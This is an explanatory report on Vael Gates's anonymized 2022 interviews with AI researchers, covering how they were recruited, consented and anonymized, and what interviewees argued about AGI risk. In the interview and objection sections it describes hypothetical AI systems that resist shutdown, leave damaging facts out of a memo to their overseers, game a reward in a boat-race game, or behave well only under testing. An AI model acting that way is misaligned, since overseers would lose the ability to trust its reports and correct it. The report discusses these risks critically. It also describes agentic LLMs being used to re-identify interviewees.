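# Vael Gates's anonymized interviews with AI researchers: how the transcripts were made and what they show

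## What Gates released, and when

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field and the dangers that much more capable AI systems might bring. On 9 May 2022 Gates posted eleven anonymized transcripts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about AI risk. By February 2023, 83 transcripts were public, along with a statistical report on all the interviews.

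According to Stanford's biography page, *Vael Gates*, Gates received a doctorate in neuroscience from UC Berkeley in 2021, specializing in computational cognitive science, which builds mathematical models of how people think. Gates modeled how people collaborate and also did research connected with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group that works on keeping AI systems in line with human interests. So Gates knew the arguments about AI risk and had taken a side. In a public talk in June 2022, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, Gates (2022) said that human-level general AI would probably arrive within our lifetimes and that far too little effort was going into making it safe.

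### Why anyone wanted to know

The interviews focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical technology with no settled definition. For the talk, Gates used Wikipedia's definition, the ability to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human being can. In the interviews, Gates described it more loosely as AI that could do all the jobs people do today, or as a "CEO AI". The interviewees' forecasts are about AGI in this looser sense.

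AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. In the talk, Gates explained the difficulty with a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted a program to learn to win races, but they rewarded it for points. It found a corner of the course where it could circle endlessly and collect bonus items, which earned more points than racing did. That failure was harmless, but two of Gates's core questions concerned the same problem in far more capable systems. In the alignment question, Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and whether that is dangerous. In the shutdown question, Gates asked whether such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and whether that is dangerous. Gates used an example from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell to explain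 this incentive. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. If that reasoning holds, people may get only one chance to set a powerful system's goals correctly.

In 2022 few AI researchers worked on making advanced AI safe. Gates told the Stanford audience that this group was growing more slowly than the much larger one trying to make AI more capable. Anyone hoping to change that had to persuade people outside the safety community, but knew little about how those people would respond.

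Gates cited a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues of researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, the two major conferences in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data). The median forecast among the 352 respondents was a 50% chance that within about 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. But that figure doesn't show why respondents chose their answers. Someone may have given a low number after studying the alignment argument and finding a flaw, or just to be polite, without ever having encountered the argument.

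Conversation can reveal the reasons for researchers' views, and Gates was not the first to try it. *Conversation with Michael Littman* (jefftk, 2017), by a writer assessing the risk from superintelligent AI, summarizes a talk with a Brown University computer scientist, held to learn why he saw little value in work on long-term AI risk. Gates conducted nearly a hundred interviews of this kind. The announcement of the June talk, Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates* (2022), gave a broader reason for them, that society does not understand how AI developers see the benefits and risks of their own work.

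### The first release

Gates's short post of 9 May, *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), linked to eleven transcripts of Zoom interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long. Six were with people from the conference sample, who had 2021 papers at NeurIPS or ICML. The other five were with the selected researchers, whom Gates had informally classed as "particularly useful to talk to about their opinions about safety" and who were generally more senior people at specific organizations. Gates also included a "README" document with the approximate interview script, the resources Gates sent to interviewees afterwards, and informal notes on the interviews.

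The release included no analysis. Gates wrote that they hoped to add some later but wanted to get some transcripts out quickly. The stated purpose was to help people planning similar projects, who Gates thought should first read two or three of the transcripts to see how it goes when an outsider raises these questions with an experienced researcher.

In the post's personal notes, Gates worried that young effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whom put AI risk near the top of the list) imagined AI researchers as people much like themselves who had not yet been persuaded. Gates had the impression that people with established careers have worked-out views of the world, and that a new idea has to be fitted into those views through dialogue. Gates compared the interviewer to a therapist, because the relationship affects how open the other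 person is, regardless of how good the arguments are. Gates also invited someone else to take over the project. The first release was therefore closer to a training aid for outreach than to a dataset, which helps explain its odd mixture of interviewees.

Gates's *Interview with cvgig* (2022), dated 24 March, illustrates the format. It replaces the interviewee's name with a string of five letters, timestamps each turn, and marks removed text with a bracketed ellipsis. The first cut comes near the start, where about half a minute of further description is missing after the interviewee says that they are a computational neuroscientist.

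Gates first asks what excites and worries the interviewee about AI, then asks them to describe the world at least 50 years from now. Gates then gives a prepared speech covering AI from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, to GPT-3, a language model that could write passable text, translate a little and do some coding and mathematics. Gates suggests that if money, talent, better algorithms and better hardware keep coming, the field might reach very general systems, or it might hit a ceiling. Gates then asks whether there will ever be a CEO AI or a scientist AI, and if so, when.

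That topic takes up some eighteen minutes before Gates reaches the alignment question, using a thought experiment in which somebody tells a CEO AI to maximize profits while trying not to run out of money, exploit people or cause side effects. Gates says the difficulty is that nobody knows how to turn human values into mathematics that a machine can optimize. Gates also argues for this concern during the interview. When the interviewee doubts that present methods will lead to general AI, Gates answers that the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI keep getting results they would not have expected. The transcripts therefore record people responding to a case for concern made by their interviewer.

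### How the 97 add up

The same post mentioned another 86 interviews, which Gates had conducted for an academic study supervised by an institutional review board, the university committee that reviews research on human subjects. The eleven published interviews were not part of that study. The sources therefore divide the 97 interviews in two ways, by project (86 + 11) and by how Gates found the interviewees (92 + 5).

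| | Conference sample | Selected researchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Academic study | 86 | 0 | 86 |
| Interview series | 92 | 5 | 97 |

The five selected researchers make up 45% of the eleven interviews in the first release, but only about 5% of the series. Replying to a reader of the post, Gates said that the five had thought about alignment an unusual amount, and that most people in the larger sample had not heard of it or thought much about the world 50 years out. Someone who has read only the first eleven transcripts could therefore overestimate how familiar the interviewees were with alignment.

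Descriptions of the two groups vary slightly between publications. The May post says the conference researchers were chosen from accepted papers, while the later web page *Interviews* says they were chosen at random from submissions and describes the selected researchers as outside recommendations. The interview counts also differ. Stanford HAI advertised the June talk as drawing on "over 70 interviews", and by the time Gates gave the talk the number was 86.

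Gates held the 86 study interviews between 2 February and 4 March 2022. Gates pointed out in the talk that this was before a run of striking new systems in April and May, including the language model PaLM and DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. So when interviewees call current AI narrow or brittle, they have roughly GPT-3 in mind as the state of the art.

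### From eleven transcripts to 83

Gates first presented the findings publicly on 1 June 2022, at a seminar held by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. Gates spent the first 23 minutes on the argument that advanced AI could lead to human extinction, then described the study and its interim results. Gates presented these results as lists of tags, which are short labels attached to transcript passages so that similar answers can be counted. When a reader of the May post asked for a summary of the main insights, Gates referred them to this talk.

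Gates released the finished analysis on 2 February 2023, together with a website named AI Risk Discussions. According to the announcement, *“AI Risk Discussions” website* (Gates, 2023), Maheen Shermohammed wrote the statistical report, using tags that Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang had applied to all the interviews. Lukas Trötzmüller wrote an interactive walkthrough of the common views, and Michael Keenan led the building of the site. The site also had a page of readings and one headed "what can I do?".

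The largest addition was 72 transcripts from the 86 study interviews. In May 2022 Gates had written that the transcripts of those 86 interviews would not become public. Gates released the 72 nine months later, after the researchers concerned had given permission and a large group of helpers had anonymized the transcripts. Together with the original eleven, they make a public set of 83. The other fourteen interviews remain private, but the report's statistics cover all 97, so outsiders who check its counts against the transcripts will be missing about one interview in seven.

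Some parts of the site are more neutral than others. The transcripts are the primary record, and the counts in this report come from them. The tagged quotes are only a sample of quotations paired with their labels, which shows how the tagging worked but is not enough to redo it. The walkthrough sets out what researchers commonly said and then gives counterarguments explaining why one might still be concerned. Gates wanted a site that people could usefully forward to technical AI researchers, and the walkthrough is best read as part of that effort. The transcripts are a better source for the strongest version of an interviewee's objection.

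Two interviewees, Michael Littman and David Duvenaud, later gave up their anonymity and allowed their interviews to be published. Gates linked to both in comments posted under the name VG. Littman, the Brown computer scientist from the 2017 conversation, went on to lead AI work at the US National Science Foundation and then became Brown's first associate provost for artificial intelligence (Baek 2025, *Brown Alumni Magazine Interviews Michael Littman About His New Role*). Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, was much closer to the safety community. He calls himself a "hanger-on to the AI safety world" (Gates 2022, *Interview with David Duvenaud*). According to his CV, he led a team on alignment evaluations at the AI company Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024.

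With these two, a reader can compare what a person said in early 2022 with what that person did before and after. The anonymous transcripts are designed to prevent this. The Duvenaud text is edited, with bracketed notes replacing a personal story and a private discussion. It also shows that the script was only approximate. Gates tells Duvenaud that there are four sections of questions and begins with what motivates his work, a topic that the cvgig interview skips.

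### Where the material is now

A GitHub site under Victoria Brook's name hosts a copy of the collection. Its *Interviews* page lists the talk, the report, the 83 transcripts with a README, the tagged quotes and the walkthrough. Brook is connected to the project through Arkose, a nonprofit that Gates founded to draw machine learning professionals into safety research. Arkose announced that Brook would succeed Gates as executive director, but it has since closed for lack of funding. In its closing statement, Arkose said it expected its lists of safety papers, job and funding opportunities, and researchers to stay online, but it gave no such assurance about the interviews.

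The archive therefore depends on one person's web space and some Google documents that hold individual transcripts, including the cvgig and Duvenaud interviews. Older links, including the one at the top of the Duvenaud transcript, point to the AI Risk Discussions site at its original address. Anyone citing the interviews would do better to cite Brook's copy and save the transcripts they rely on.

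## Recruiting, consent and anonymization

Every interview in the series began with a cold email. Gates told a reader of the May 2022 post that the emails resembled academic survey invitations, offering a sum of money for a set amount of time, and didn't mention AI safety. In the emails, Gates wrote as a Stanford postdoctoral fellow studying how "productive and active AI researchers" perceive AI and the future of the field. They included two sample questions, one about the largest benefits and risks of AI and the other about the attitudes that the recipient would want colleagues to have.

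Gates asked both questions, but the interviews were mainly about something else. Of the 97 interviewees, 41 gave some answer to the question about colleagues, while 95 responded to the alignment question and 91 to the shutdown question, neither of which was in the email's introduction.

Gates told the Stanford audience in June that the first email left out the risks of advanced AI to avoid biasing the sample. An invitation to discuss dangerous AI would probably have attracted researchers already worried about it and put off those who thought the subject silly, and Gates wanted to hear from both.

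The drawback was that people could arrive without knowing what the conversation was for. About 15 minutes into *Interview with cvgig*, the interviewee says they don't know who their audience is supposed to be. After the last question, they ask whether the interview is just for Gates or for some group. Gates then mentions, for the first time, belonging to the AI alignment community and wanting to see what researchers think of the safety arguments. Researchers who withhold a study's purpose usually explain it at the end, but here Gates explained it because the interviewee asked.

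Gates's affiliation could also have misled people invited for the first release. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates notes that the project was not associated with Stanford, and lists "status markers" among the things that probably helped. Gates did work at Stanford, so the introduction was accurate, but a recipient could easily have taken the email for an invitation to a university study unless the rest of it explained that the project was separate. Anyone who reuses the wording should also say who is responsible for the project.

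### Who answered

Gates recalled that the response rate among the conference researchers was usually below 5%. At exactly 5%, the 92 interviews in the conference sample would have taken 1,840 emails, so the real number was probably higher. Gates had not tested different versions of the email against each other, so we can't tell whether the money, the Stanford name or the choice of sample questions had the most effect on the response rate.

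Gates paid more for the eleven interviews of the first release than for those in the academic study, and doubted that the selected researchers would have talked without the money. The money mattered less to others, such as the cvgig interviewee, who says at the end that they wouldn't need to be paid for a conversation like this one.

The phrase "randomly selected" on the project's *Interviews* page fairly describes how Gates chose whom to write to, but the recipients chose whether to answer, and usually at least nineteen in twenty did not. Suppose Gates had written to 2,000 researchers drawn at random, half of whom enjoy speculating about the future of AI and half of whom don't. If 6% of the first group and 3% of the second accepted, the sample would contain 60 enthusiasts and 30 others, for an overall response rate of 4.5%. Enthusiasts would make up two thirds of the sample instead of half,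 even though the invitations were random.

Gates wrote that the low response rate biased the sample towards friendly, sociable people who had time and who wanted to talk about their work, to help out or to earn the money. Leaving AI safety out of the email helped prevent people from selecting themselves by their views on safety, but did nothing to prevent selection by temperament or free time. This limits how far the percentages apply to the field as a whole.

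### Consent before and consent after

The eleven people in the first release agreed before their interviews that Gates might share anonymized transcripts. The other 86 had joined the academic study, whose transcripts Gates did not plan to publish at the time. The study's review board was responsible for checking, among other things, what participants would learn about the research and what would happen to their data.

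These procedures were careful by the standards of AI research. McKee (2023) found that roughly 9% of recent papers at NeurIPS and AAAI, two large AI conferences, involve original data collected from people. Fewer than a quarter of those papers report independent ethical review, informed consent or payment. Gates reported consent and payment for the eleven interviews, though the ethics board reviewed only the academic study.

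On 29 July 2022, about five months after the interviews, Gates emailed the 86 interviewees and asked each to answer yes or no to the statement "I consent to sharing my anonymized transcript publicly." Gates also asked two questions about whether the interview had affected them. After a reminder, 82 people had replied; 72 agreed to publication and ten declined. Gates counted the four who never answered as refusals, so fourteen transcripts were kept private.

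The *Interviews* page gives 83 as the number of researchers who agreed to share their transcripts, which combines eleven who agreed before the interview with 72 who agreed after it. The 72 were better informed, because by July they knew what Gates had asked them and roughly what they had said, while the eleven had agreed to release a conversation whose main subject the invitation hadn't mentioned.

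The Duvenaud interview took place on 2 February, the first day of the academic study. At the end, Duvenaud tells Gates that he would love to read the paper later and see what other people thought. A participant at the time might therefore have expected a paper. Expecting a paper does not amount to agreeing to the release of a transcript, however harmless its contents, so Gates was right to treat publication as a new request.

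Asking for consent afterwards also has drawbacks. After five months, people may have forgotten an awkward remark, and a yes-or-no question doesn't let them agree on condition that a passage is removed. Sending the anonymized text with the request would solve both problems, but it would mean preparing some transcripts that are never published. The 72 may also have spoken more frankly than the eleven, because they didn't expect publication and the eleven knew it was possible. This is a guess from the timing, and nobody can test it without knowing what the eleven held back.

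Gates asked participants for consent again before publishing anything from the 86 interviews. The AI company Anthropic took a different approach in December 2025, when it published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI. An AI tool named Anthropic Interviewer had conducted them. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reports that the script for general workers assured them that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you." Li showed that some of the scientists interviewed were identifiable, and urged the company to take the data down, at least temporarily, explain the risk to participants and ask for their consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts and that its redactions were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard."

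### How the helpers edited the text

Gates documented who edited the transcripts more fully than how they did it. In the May post, Gates thanks Sam Huang, Angelica Belo and Kitt Morjanova for helping to clean up the first eleven transcripts. The February 2023 announcement, *“AI Risk Discussions” website*, credits "an army of people" with anonymizing the newer set. Neither post contains rules for what to remove. Le Foll describes a similar process more clearly in *Semi-structured interviews with linguists about Open Science*. Speech-recognition software on a local machine drafted the transcripts of 26 interviews from early 2025, and Le Foll and two student assistants then checked, corrected and anonymized them by hand.

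Readers have to infer the anonymization rules for Gates's transcripts from the files. Codes such as "cvgig" replace the interviewees' names, and the transcripts label Gates "VG" and the other speaker "Interviewee".

The helpers also removed passages. The cvgig transcript has a cut just before the goodbyes as well as the one near its start. The first eleven transcripts are not complete, though Gates called them "raw", which is accurate in that nobody had summarized or analyzed them.

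The Duvenaud transcript has ellipses too, along with short summaries in brackets. One summary stands in for a discussion of a more specific research area, and others for the names of some collaborators or a mention of a funder. The summaries are much more useful than the ellipses because they show what sort of thing is missing. The mark "[inaudible]" only means that the transcriber couldn't make out a word. Duvenaud's remarks about the safety researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson are intact, so the editors seem to have removed personal connections but kept the names of public figures.

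Gates asks Duvenaud when he first heard about AI safety, and the transcript replaces his whole answer with a note that he mentions an early example of discussing the concept. The summary is helpful, but it doesn't give the year, which anyone studying how these ideas spread among researchers would want.

A transcript that names the interviewee isn't necessarily complete. Duvenaud's has his name in the title but still has cuts. Some protect other people, such as someone he mentions who is building AI tools that could be used for control, because his consent to be named doesn't cover them. Other cuts remove details about his research, even though the first page links to his university homepage, where his research is public. These are probably left over from a version prepared before he gave up his anonymity, but Gates doesn't explain them.

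### What a reader needs to know about the speaker

The cvgig file retains a good deal of identifying detail, including the date, the timestamps, and the interviewee's subfield, hesitations, repeated phrases and laughter (marked "[chuckle]"). Such details are called quasi-identifiers because each one fits many people but a combination may fit very few. A colleague who remembers that someone gave an interview that week needs far fewer of them to identify the interviewee than a stranger does.

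Most of these details are also useful. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, partway through the series. Gates told the Stanford audience that interviewees brought up the invasion and that it may have made the world seem less stable to them. The interview dates show that Duvenaud spoke before the invasion and the cvgig interviewee after it. The timestamps show that the first cut in the cvgig transcript is too short to have removed a long argument. The hesitations help a reader distinguish a settled opinion from one the speaker is forming on the spot.

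The subfield matters most. When the cvgig interviewee doubts that present methods will lead to general AI, it helps to know that they study brains rather than train large language models. But the cut right after the job title removes the evidence of how close their work is to the systems under discussion. The file doesn't give a career stage either, so a reader can't tell whether the interviewee is a second-year student or a professor.

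Gates's team looked up interviewees' fields on personal websites and Google Scholar, and also recorded their professional rank and citation records, but published this information only in aggregate. The tables list any country or rank with a single interviewee as "Other". Aggregation protects small groups less well. Two interviewees described their area as long-term AI safety, and the tables show that both accepted the alignment argument, so anyone who knew who the two were would also know their answers.

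### Re-identification since 2022

The 72 researchers gave permission in July 2022, when matching an anonymous interview to a person generally took expertise and patience. AI systems that can search the web have since made it faster and cheaper. Li tested them on the 125 scientists in the Anthropic release. Twenty-four had mentioned published work, and Li found the specific publication for six of them. Some were dissertations, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

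Later results also suggest that some interviewees can be identified, though individual matches are less certain. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), an AI agent proposed identities for 11 of 33 scientists from the same release, but two of those 11 transcripts partly contradicted the match. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), a first pass over all 1,250 interviews produced a candidate with high or very high confidence for 124 (9.9%). These candidates can still be wrong, and repeated runs on the same transcript sometimes gave different names.

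None of these rates carries over directly to Gates's transcripts. The Anthropic tool began its interviews with scientists by asking them to describe a recent research project, then drew out more details with follow-up questions. Gates asked for a few sentences about the person's area, and the helpers cut much of the answer in the two transcripts described here. That removes the material most useful for the matches in Li's study. But Gates also published which two conferences the 92 came from and the year, which leaves far fewer people they could be.

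Li points out that the risk also grows with time, because researchers publish more papers and search tools improve. Gates could not have explained in 2022 what an AI agent would be able to do in 2026, and a participant who now wants to withdraw can't get back the copies other people have saved. Somebody publishing similar transcripts today could warn participants about this risk and delete more than Gates's helpers did.

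Deleting more from the transcripts makes them less useful, so the choice of what to delete matters. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a method in which a language model identifies the main topic of an interview, keeps the details relevant to it, and replaces other details with more general wording. In Gates's interviews, the main topic would be the future of AI, and the speaker's own research would be treated as background and generalized. The method suits these interviews poorly because readers need that background to judge how much the speaker's opinion is worth. A broad label at the top of each transcript, such as "computer vision, PhD student", would keep much of the background's value while adding very little that someone could use to search for the speaker.

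## What the interviewees argued, and how readers answered

*Interview with cvgig* lasts 39 minutes and follows Gates's script closely, so it is a good transcript to start with. The interviewee, a computational neuroscientist, accepts much of what Gates says about dangerous AI, but often for different reasons, which a reader who stops at the first "I agree" will miss.

### The cvgig interview from start to finish

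Gates begins by asking about the biggest benefits and risks of AI. The neuroscientist values AI as a tool for understanding the brain, cognition and the physical world. They name government surveillance and military targeting as risks, which could harm large numbers of people automatically. In both answers, AI is a tool that people use. Later, when Gates describes systems that act against their owners, the neuroscientist keeps returning to the people in charge.

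Gates then asks what the world will be like at least 50 years from now. The neuroscientist dislikes this kind of speculation and expects "the same news with a different veneer". They predict self-driving cars and more powerful technology, but expect people to be as kind or cruel to each other as they are now. Society could collapse, though they think climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war is a more likely cause than AI.

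The longest discussion is about AGI. The neuroscientist points out that any curve that eventually levels off can look exponential at the start, so rapid progress doesn't show that the limit is far away. They think current methods are very unlikely to produce general AI. When Gates presses for a date, they say more than 50 years, but can't say whether that means a hundred years or a thousand. As a forecast, this answer gives a lower bound but no upper bound.

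The neuroscientist expects general intelligence to need an agent with a body that learns while it perceives. They also have hopes for neuromorphic hardware, chips whose circuits behave like the units of a neural network. Such chips can't run arbitrary programs, but they can learn continuously on little energy. The neuroscientist sees a more fundamental gap in that researchers don't understand what their networks are doing. As evidence, they cite adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a network give a bizarre answer though a person would see nothing odd.

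They blame money for this neglect. Companies profit from small gains over their competitors, and most papers at the major conferences report such gains without examining how the network works. The neuroscientist expects the field to reach a point where it can't progress without better understanding. Gates guesses that researchers would then put a lot of effort into interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network.

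A LessWrong reader doubted this, arguing that a stuck field usually advances through a side branch that doesn't have the problem, and that theory often explains a technique only after somebody has found it by tinkering. If so, AI could become much more capable without anyone understanding it better, and the wall the neuroscientist described might not delay it for long. The neuroscientist also admits that their scepticism may be biased, because they don't want to work on scaling up systems.

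In the alignment question, Gates's technical worry about the profit-maximizing CEO AI is that nobody knows how to turn human values into mathematics. The neuroscientist says "I completely agree", but mostly goes on to doubt that a society or a company could ever agree on the objective. They argue that a machine that gave people what they wanted would have to be a person, or have complete control over people, and then it would just be a tool in somebody's system of control. They say companies and governments already abuse people, and they see this as a question of values more than of whether a system does what we think it should.

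That is a political objection to AI bosses, and it would still apply even if engineers could copy one person's wishes into a machine perfectly. Gates notices this and asks about an AI that serves a single owner and checks in often for feedback. The neuroscientist agrees that this could still go wrong, because nobody would understand how the system worked. This second answer is the one to cite in support of Gates's argument.

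In the story that accompanies the shutdown question, people must approve the CEO AI's big plans based on a one-page memo. The AI works out that certain facts would lead them to switch it off, making the profit less likely, so it leaves those facts out. Nobody has given it a wish to survive, but like Russell's coffee robot, it has a reason to stay on because doing so helps it achieve its goal.

The neuroscientist replies that this depends on the objective, and that it seems ridiculous to have a robot CEO maximize profit instead of people's happiness. They add that even a better objective could go wrong in many ways, and mention Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as simple rules that have bad results in a complex world. They say they certainly wouldn't build such a system.

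Those who suggest a kinder objective haven't answered Gates's argument that a system optimizing for almost any goal has a reason to stay on. A machine that maximizes happiness also can't do that while it is off.

Gates next asks what the neuroscientist knows about the field. They have heard of AI safety, which they sensibly define as methods for ensuring that a system does what it is supposed to do and behaves safely in varied circumstances, but not of AI alignment. Gates explains the term, then returns to the shutdown argument and distinguishes an agent that plans against its owners from a network that misreads an altered image. The neuroscientist says such failures would be much worse in a general AI, but never discusses whether the AI would resist shutdown. They seem to accept the danger without having considered Gates's explanation for it.

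Gates asks the neuroscientist what would cause them to work on long-term risks. The neuroscientist says they would need to believe that AI was heading towards an existential risk in the next few years, or that their own work was contributing to one. "You don't have to convince me too much," they add. Gates then tells them that computational neuroscience probably isn't contributing much, that the danger won't arrive in the next couple of years, and that one paper's estimate is around 2060. Gates was being candid, but these answers implied that neither condition held. The neuroscientist concludes that the problem is "something to get to eventually".

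At the end, Gates asks the neuroscientist whether they have changed their mind about anything. They say they haven't particularly, and that they don't usually expect to in interviews. This exchange is especially relevant to people planning outreach, because the neuroscientist had granted most of the case for concern and still saw no reason to change what they worked on.

### Could GPT-3 carry out a plan?

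Another interviewee in the first release, whose transcript is coded 7ujun, argued that GPT-3 behaved like many inconsistent personalities because OpenAI had trained it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, much of it from the internet. 7ujun asked how a personality that wanted to kill all humans could form a plan and carry it out if the others kept taking its place.

Gates suggested training a model on one person's writing. 7ujun objected that this would take far more text than anybody writes. A commenter on LessWrong added that the model would also lack knowledge, since people know much more about George Washington, for example, than they write down. A recording of everything a person saw and heard would supply that knowledge, but it would include other people's words, so the model would again be learning from many personalities.

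The writer known as Gwern gave the most detailed reply. He accepted that GPT-3 was like a crowd of agents drawn from the internet, but thought 7ujun had exaggerated how hard it was to get consistent behaviour from one of them. If a user gave GPT-3 no text to continue, it would produce a different character each time. A prompt as short as a famous name followed by "says" is enough to choose one, and Gwern estimated that such a prompt contains less than 40 bits of information. Forty bits, equivalent to 40 yes-or-no answers, can single out one possibility from about a trillion, so a few words can narrow the choice a great deal. A longer history of the character's plans would narrow it further, and developers could build that history into the system. Gwern tried such a prompt with his own name and conceded that the result might not have matched him very precisely.

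He also argued that plans require less consistency than 7ujun supposed. Almost anyone who woke up in a chief executive's chair would deal with whatever problem a subordinate had just brought in, so many personalities taking turns could run a company much as one person would. This is convincing for routine work but less so for 7ujun's example, because most of the personalities presumably don't want to kill everyone and wouldn't continue the plan when their turn came.

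7ujun had noted that incoherence also limits what GPT-3 can do. The reader who had questioned Gates's guess about interpretability responded that companies want capable products, so they would work to make their systems more coherent whether or not they cared about safety. The reader added that a model could look incoherent from outside while training was producing something coherent that nobody had yet found.

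Some later models bear out the prediction about coherence. In *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky says Anthropic's Claude models have a very stable personality that changes little between versions. A Gemini model that preceded Gemini 3 was less steady, and the people working with it staged something like a mental health intervention. These are one observer's impressions, but they are good evidence that a language model doesn't have to behave like a crowd. 7ujun's argument described GPT-3 reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to its successors.

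### David Duvenaud's interview

When Gates interviewed David Duvenaud, the script was still at an early stage, and neither the CEO AI nor the memo appears in the conversation. Gates didn't ask the alignment and shutdown questions in their usual wording, but Duvenaud, who estimated that he had spent 400 or 500 hours on AI safety research, raised most of the arguments himself.

He worried that machines could make themselves more powerful in a runaway process, a worry he called mainstream among AI safety people. He also worried about ordinary governments. He thought a regime like North Korea's could become permanent even without AI, and that AI would make control easier. Until now, incompetence has eventually brought such governments down.

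Duvenaud explained the danger from AI by comparing people with monkeys. Primates produced a species slightly smarter than themselves, whose interests differed slightly from theirs, and now no monkey can affect what happens to monkeys. He expected most people to end up in a similar position once the economy no longer needed them.

He forecast that in five or ten years, expensive AI systems would be able to do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well compared with people. Companies could afford them because one expert system's output can be copied many times. After another five or ten years, computing would be cheap enough to run such systems on a large scale, and "everything will change really quickly."

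Gates summarized Duvenaud's forecast as expensive AGI in about 10 years and cheaper AGI in about 20. Duvenaud agreed, but called those dates the mode, or peak, of a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of later dates and so peaks before its median. He thought the real dates would probably be 10 or 20 years later. Quoting only the earlier dates would overstate his confidence in early AGI.

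Duvenaud thought alignment research was "doomed" but also about the best thing people could be doing. He liked practical work in which researchers train an existing model on a simulated task and check whether it still does what people want when the task changes slightly. He doubted the goal itself because an AI has to serve preferences it never observes directly, and people may be mistaken about what they want, lie about it, or be unable to explain it.

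Duvenaud gave the example of a person who tells the AI to stop. If the AI always obeys, it can never do more than the obvious things to improve that person's life. If it overrules them for their own good, as a parent might, it could be wrong about what is good for them. Duvenaud saw no way around this. He also thought that any possible future would horrify some of the billions of people on Earth. The neuroscientist made a similar point, that people can't agree on an objective, though the neuroscientist heard of alignment from Gates and Duvenaud had known about it long before.

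### The recurring objections

The most common reason interviewees gave for thinking AGI would never arrive was that they couldn't see it coming from current progress in AI. In *Interview with cvgig*, this objection rested on the failure of image and language systems outside narrow tasks and a shortage of agents that could act over time. It has held up worst of the objections, because developers have since built agents from language models, including those that Tekofsky discusses, without neuromorphic chips.

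Progress could still level off, as the neuroscientist warned, but that doesn't justify saying AGI will "never" happen. 7ujun observed that the problems and methods people call AI changed dramatically over the previous 50 years. A reader took this to mean that anyone who claims to know where the frontier will be in 50 years is overconfident. That applies both to people who rule out AGI and to people who predict a date for it.

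Many other objections don't depend on what AI could do in 2022. Some interviewees expected researchers to solve alignment in the normal course of development. The statistical report warns that this category covers a very mixed set of answers, but they share a strength, since companies do have reasons to fix products that fail. The best reply is that companies mostly fix the failures they notice. They would soon hear about incoherent text because it annoys customers straight away, but they might never learn that a memo left out a damaging fact if everyone who read it was pleased with it.

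Others replied that humans are misaligned too, so AI may be no worse than the people and institutions we already live with. Duvenaud's argument about governments is a good answer. Tyrants already have bad aims, but their incompetence and the breakdown of their regimes limit the damage. A much more capable system with equally bad aims might not have those limits. His monkey comparison also applies to a related objection, that alignment needn't be perfect. Small errors are tolerable while people can still correct them, but even slight misalignment could matter a great deal once people lose that ability.

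The case for testing is stronger, because engineers in every field find faults before a product reaches the public. But it depends on a system behaving in use as it did in the test. Adversarial examples show that a network can do well on ordinary images and fail on slightly altered ones. The memo story raises a worse possibility, that a system with something to hide from the people who approve its plans would also have a reason to behave well during testing.

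That was a thought experiment in 2022, but Tekofsky now reports that Gemini 3 repeatedly raises the idea that it is in an evaluation or a simulation. Testers can therefore no longer assume that a model won't suspect it is being tested, though this doesn't show that the model changes its behaviour to pass.

On the shutdown question, the two most common objections were that designers wouldn't choose an objective that caused the problem, and that people or other AI systems would oversee the machine. The neuroscientist made the first objection, which fails if designers only swap one ordinary goal, such as profit, for another, such as happiness. They would need an objective that made the system accept correction, and Duvenaud's example of the person who says "stop" shows why that is hard to specify. The objection reasonably describes what designers should aim for, but it depends on designers already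 knowing how to achieve it.

Oversight has a similar difficulty. The CEO AI in Gates's story already has human overseers, but they make bad decisions because they rely on a memo the AI writes. A second AI could check the memo against the original data, which would help if that AI were reliable. Duvenaud worried that even overseers who saw the danger might not be able to act. In the scenario he described to Gates, the economy depends so heavily on AI that switching it off would be devastating, and people invested in the system marginalize anyone who suggests doing so.

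Some interviewees thought misuse of AI was a bigger problem than misalignment, or that other large-scale risks were more dangerous than AGI. They could be right and Gates's arguments could still hold, because a risk can be large without being the largest. Duvenaud worried about both misuse and runaway machines, and expected AI to strengthen the institutions he already feared. The objection works best as a reason to spend time and money on other problems. That reason is at least as strong now as it was in 2022, because more capable systems are also more useful to people who want to do harm.

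## What the transcripts can and cannot prove

Soon after the first release, a reader on the EA Forum wrote that "many AI researchers are well aware of AI risk arguments" and have nuanced views about them. When this reader asked people in AI safety about AI researchers' views, they tended to guess that the researchers hadn't thought much about the subject. The reader concluded that the safety community was insular and missing the views of people who had often spent their working lives thinking about AGI.

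Gates's reply in the comments on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* was closer to the guess, except for the five selected researchers. Gates added that the conference researchers' arguments were generally less carefully thought through.

In the statistical report on all 97 interviews, 76% of interviewees had heard of AI safety in some capacity, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Safety is the broader term, and a researcher can know it from work on privacy or robustness without having heard the arguments that Gates presented. Even if all five selected researchers had heard of alignment, leaving them out would lower the 41% only to about 38%. So the reader could fairly say "many", but "most" would have been wrong. The remark about working lives fits less well, because the median interviewee had started a PhD six years earlier.

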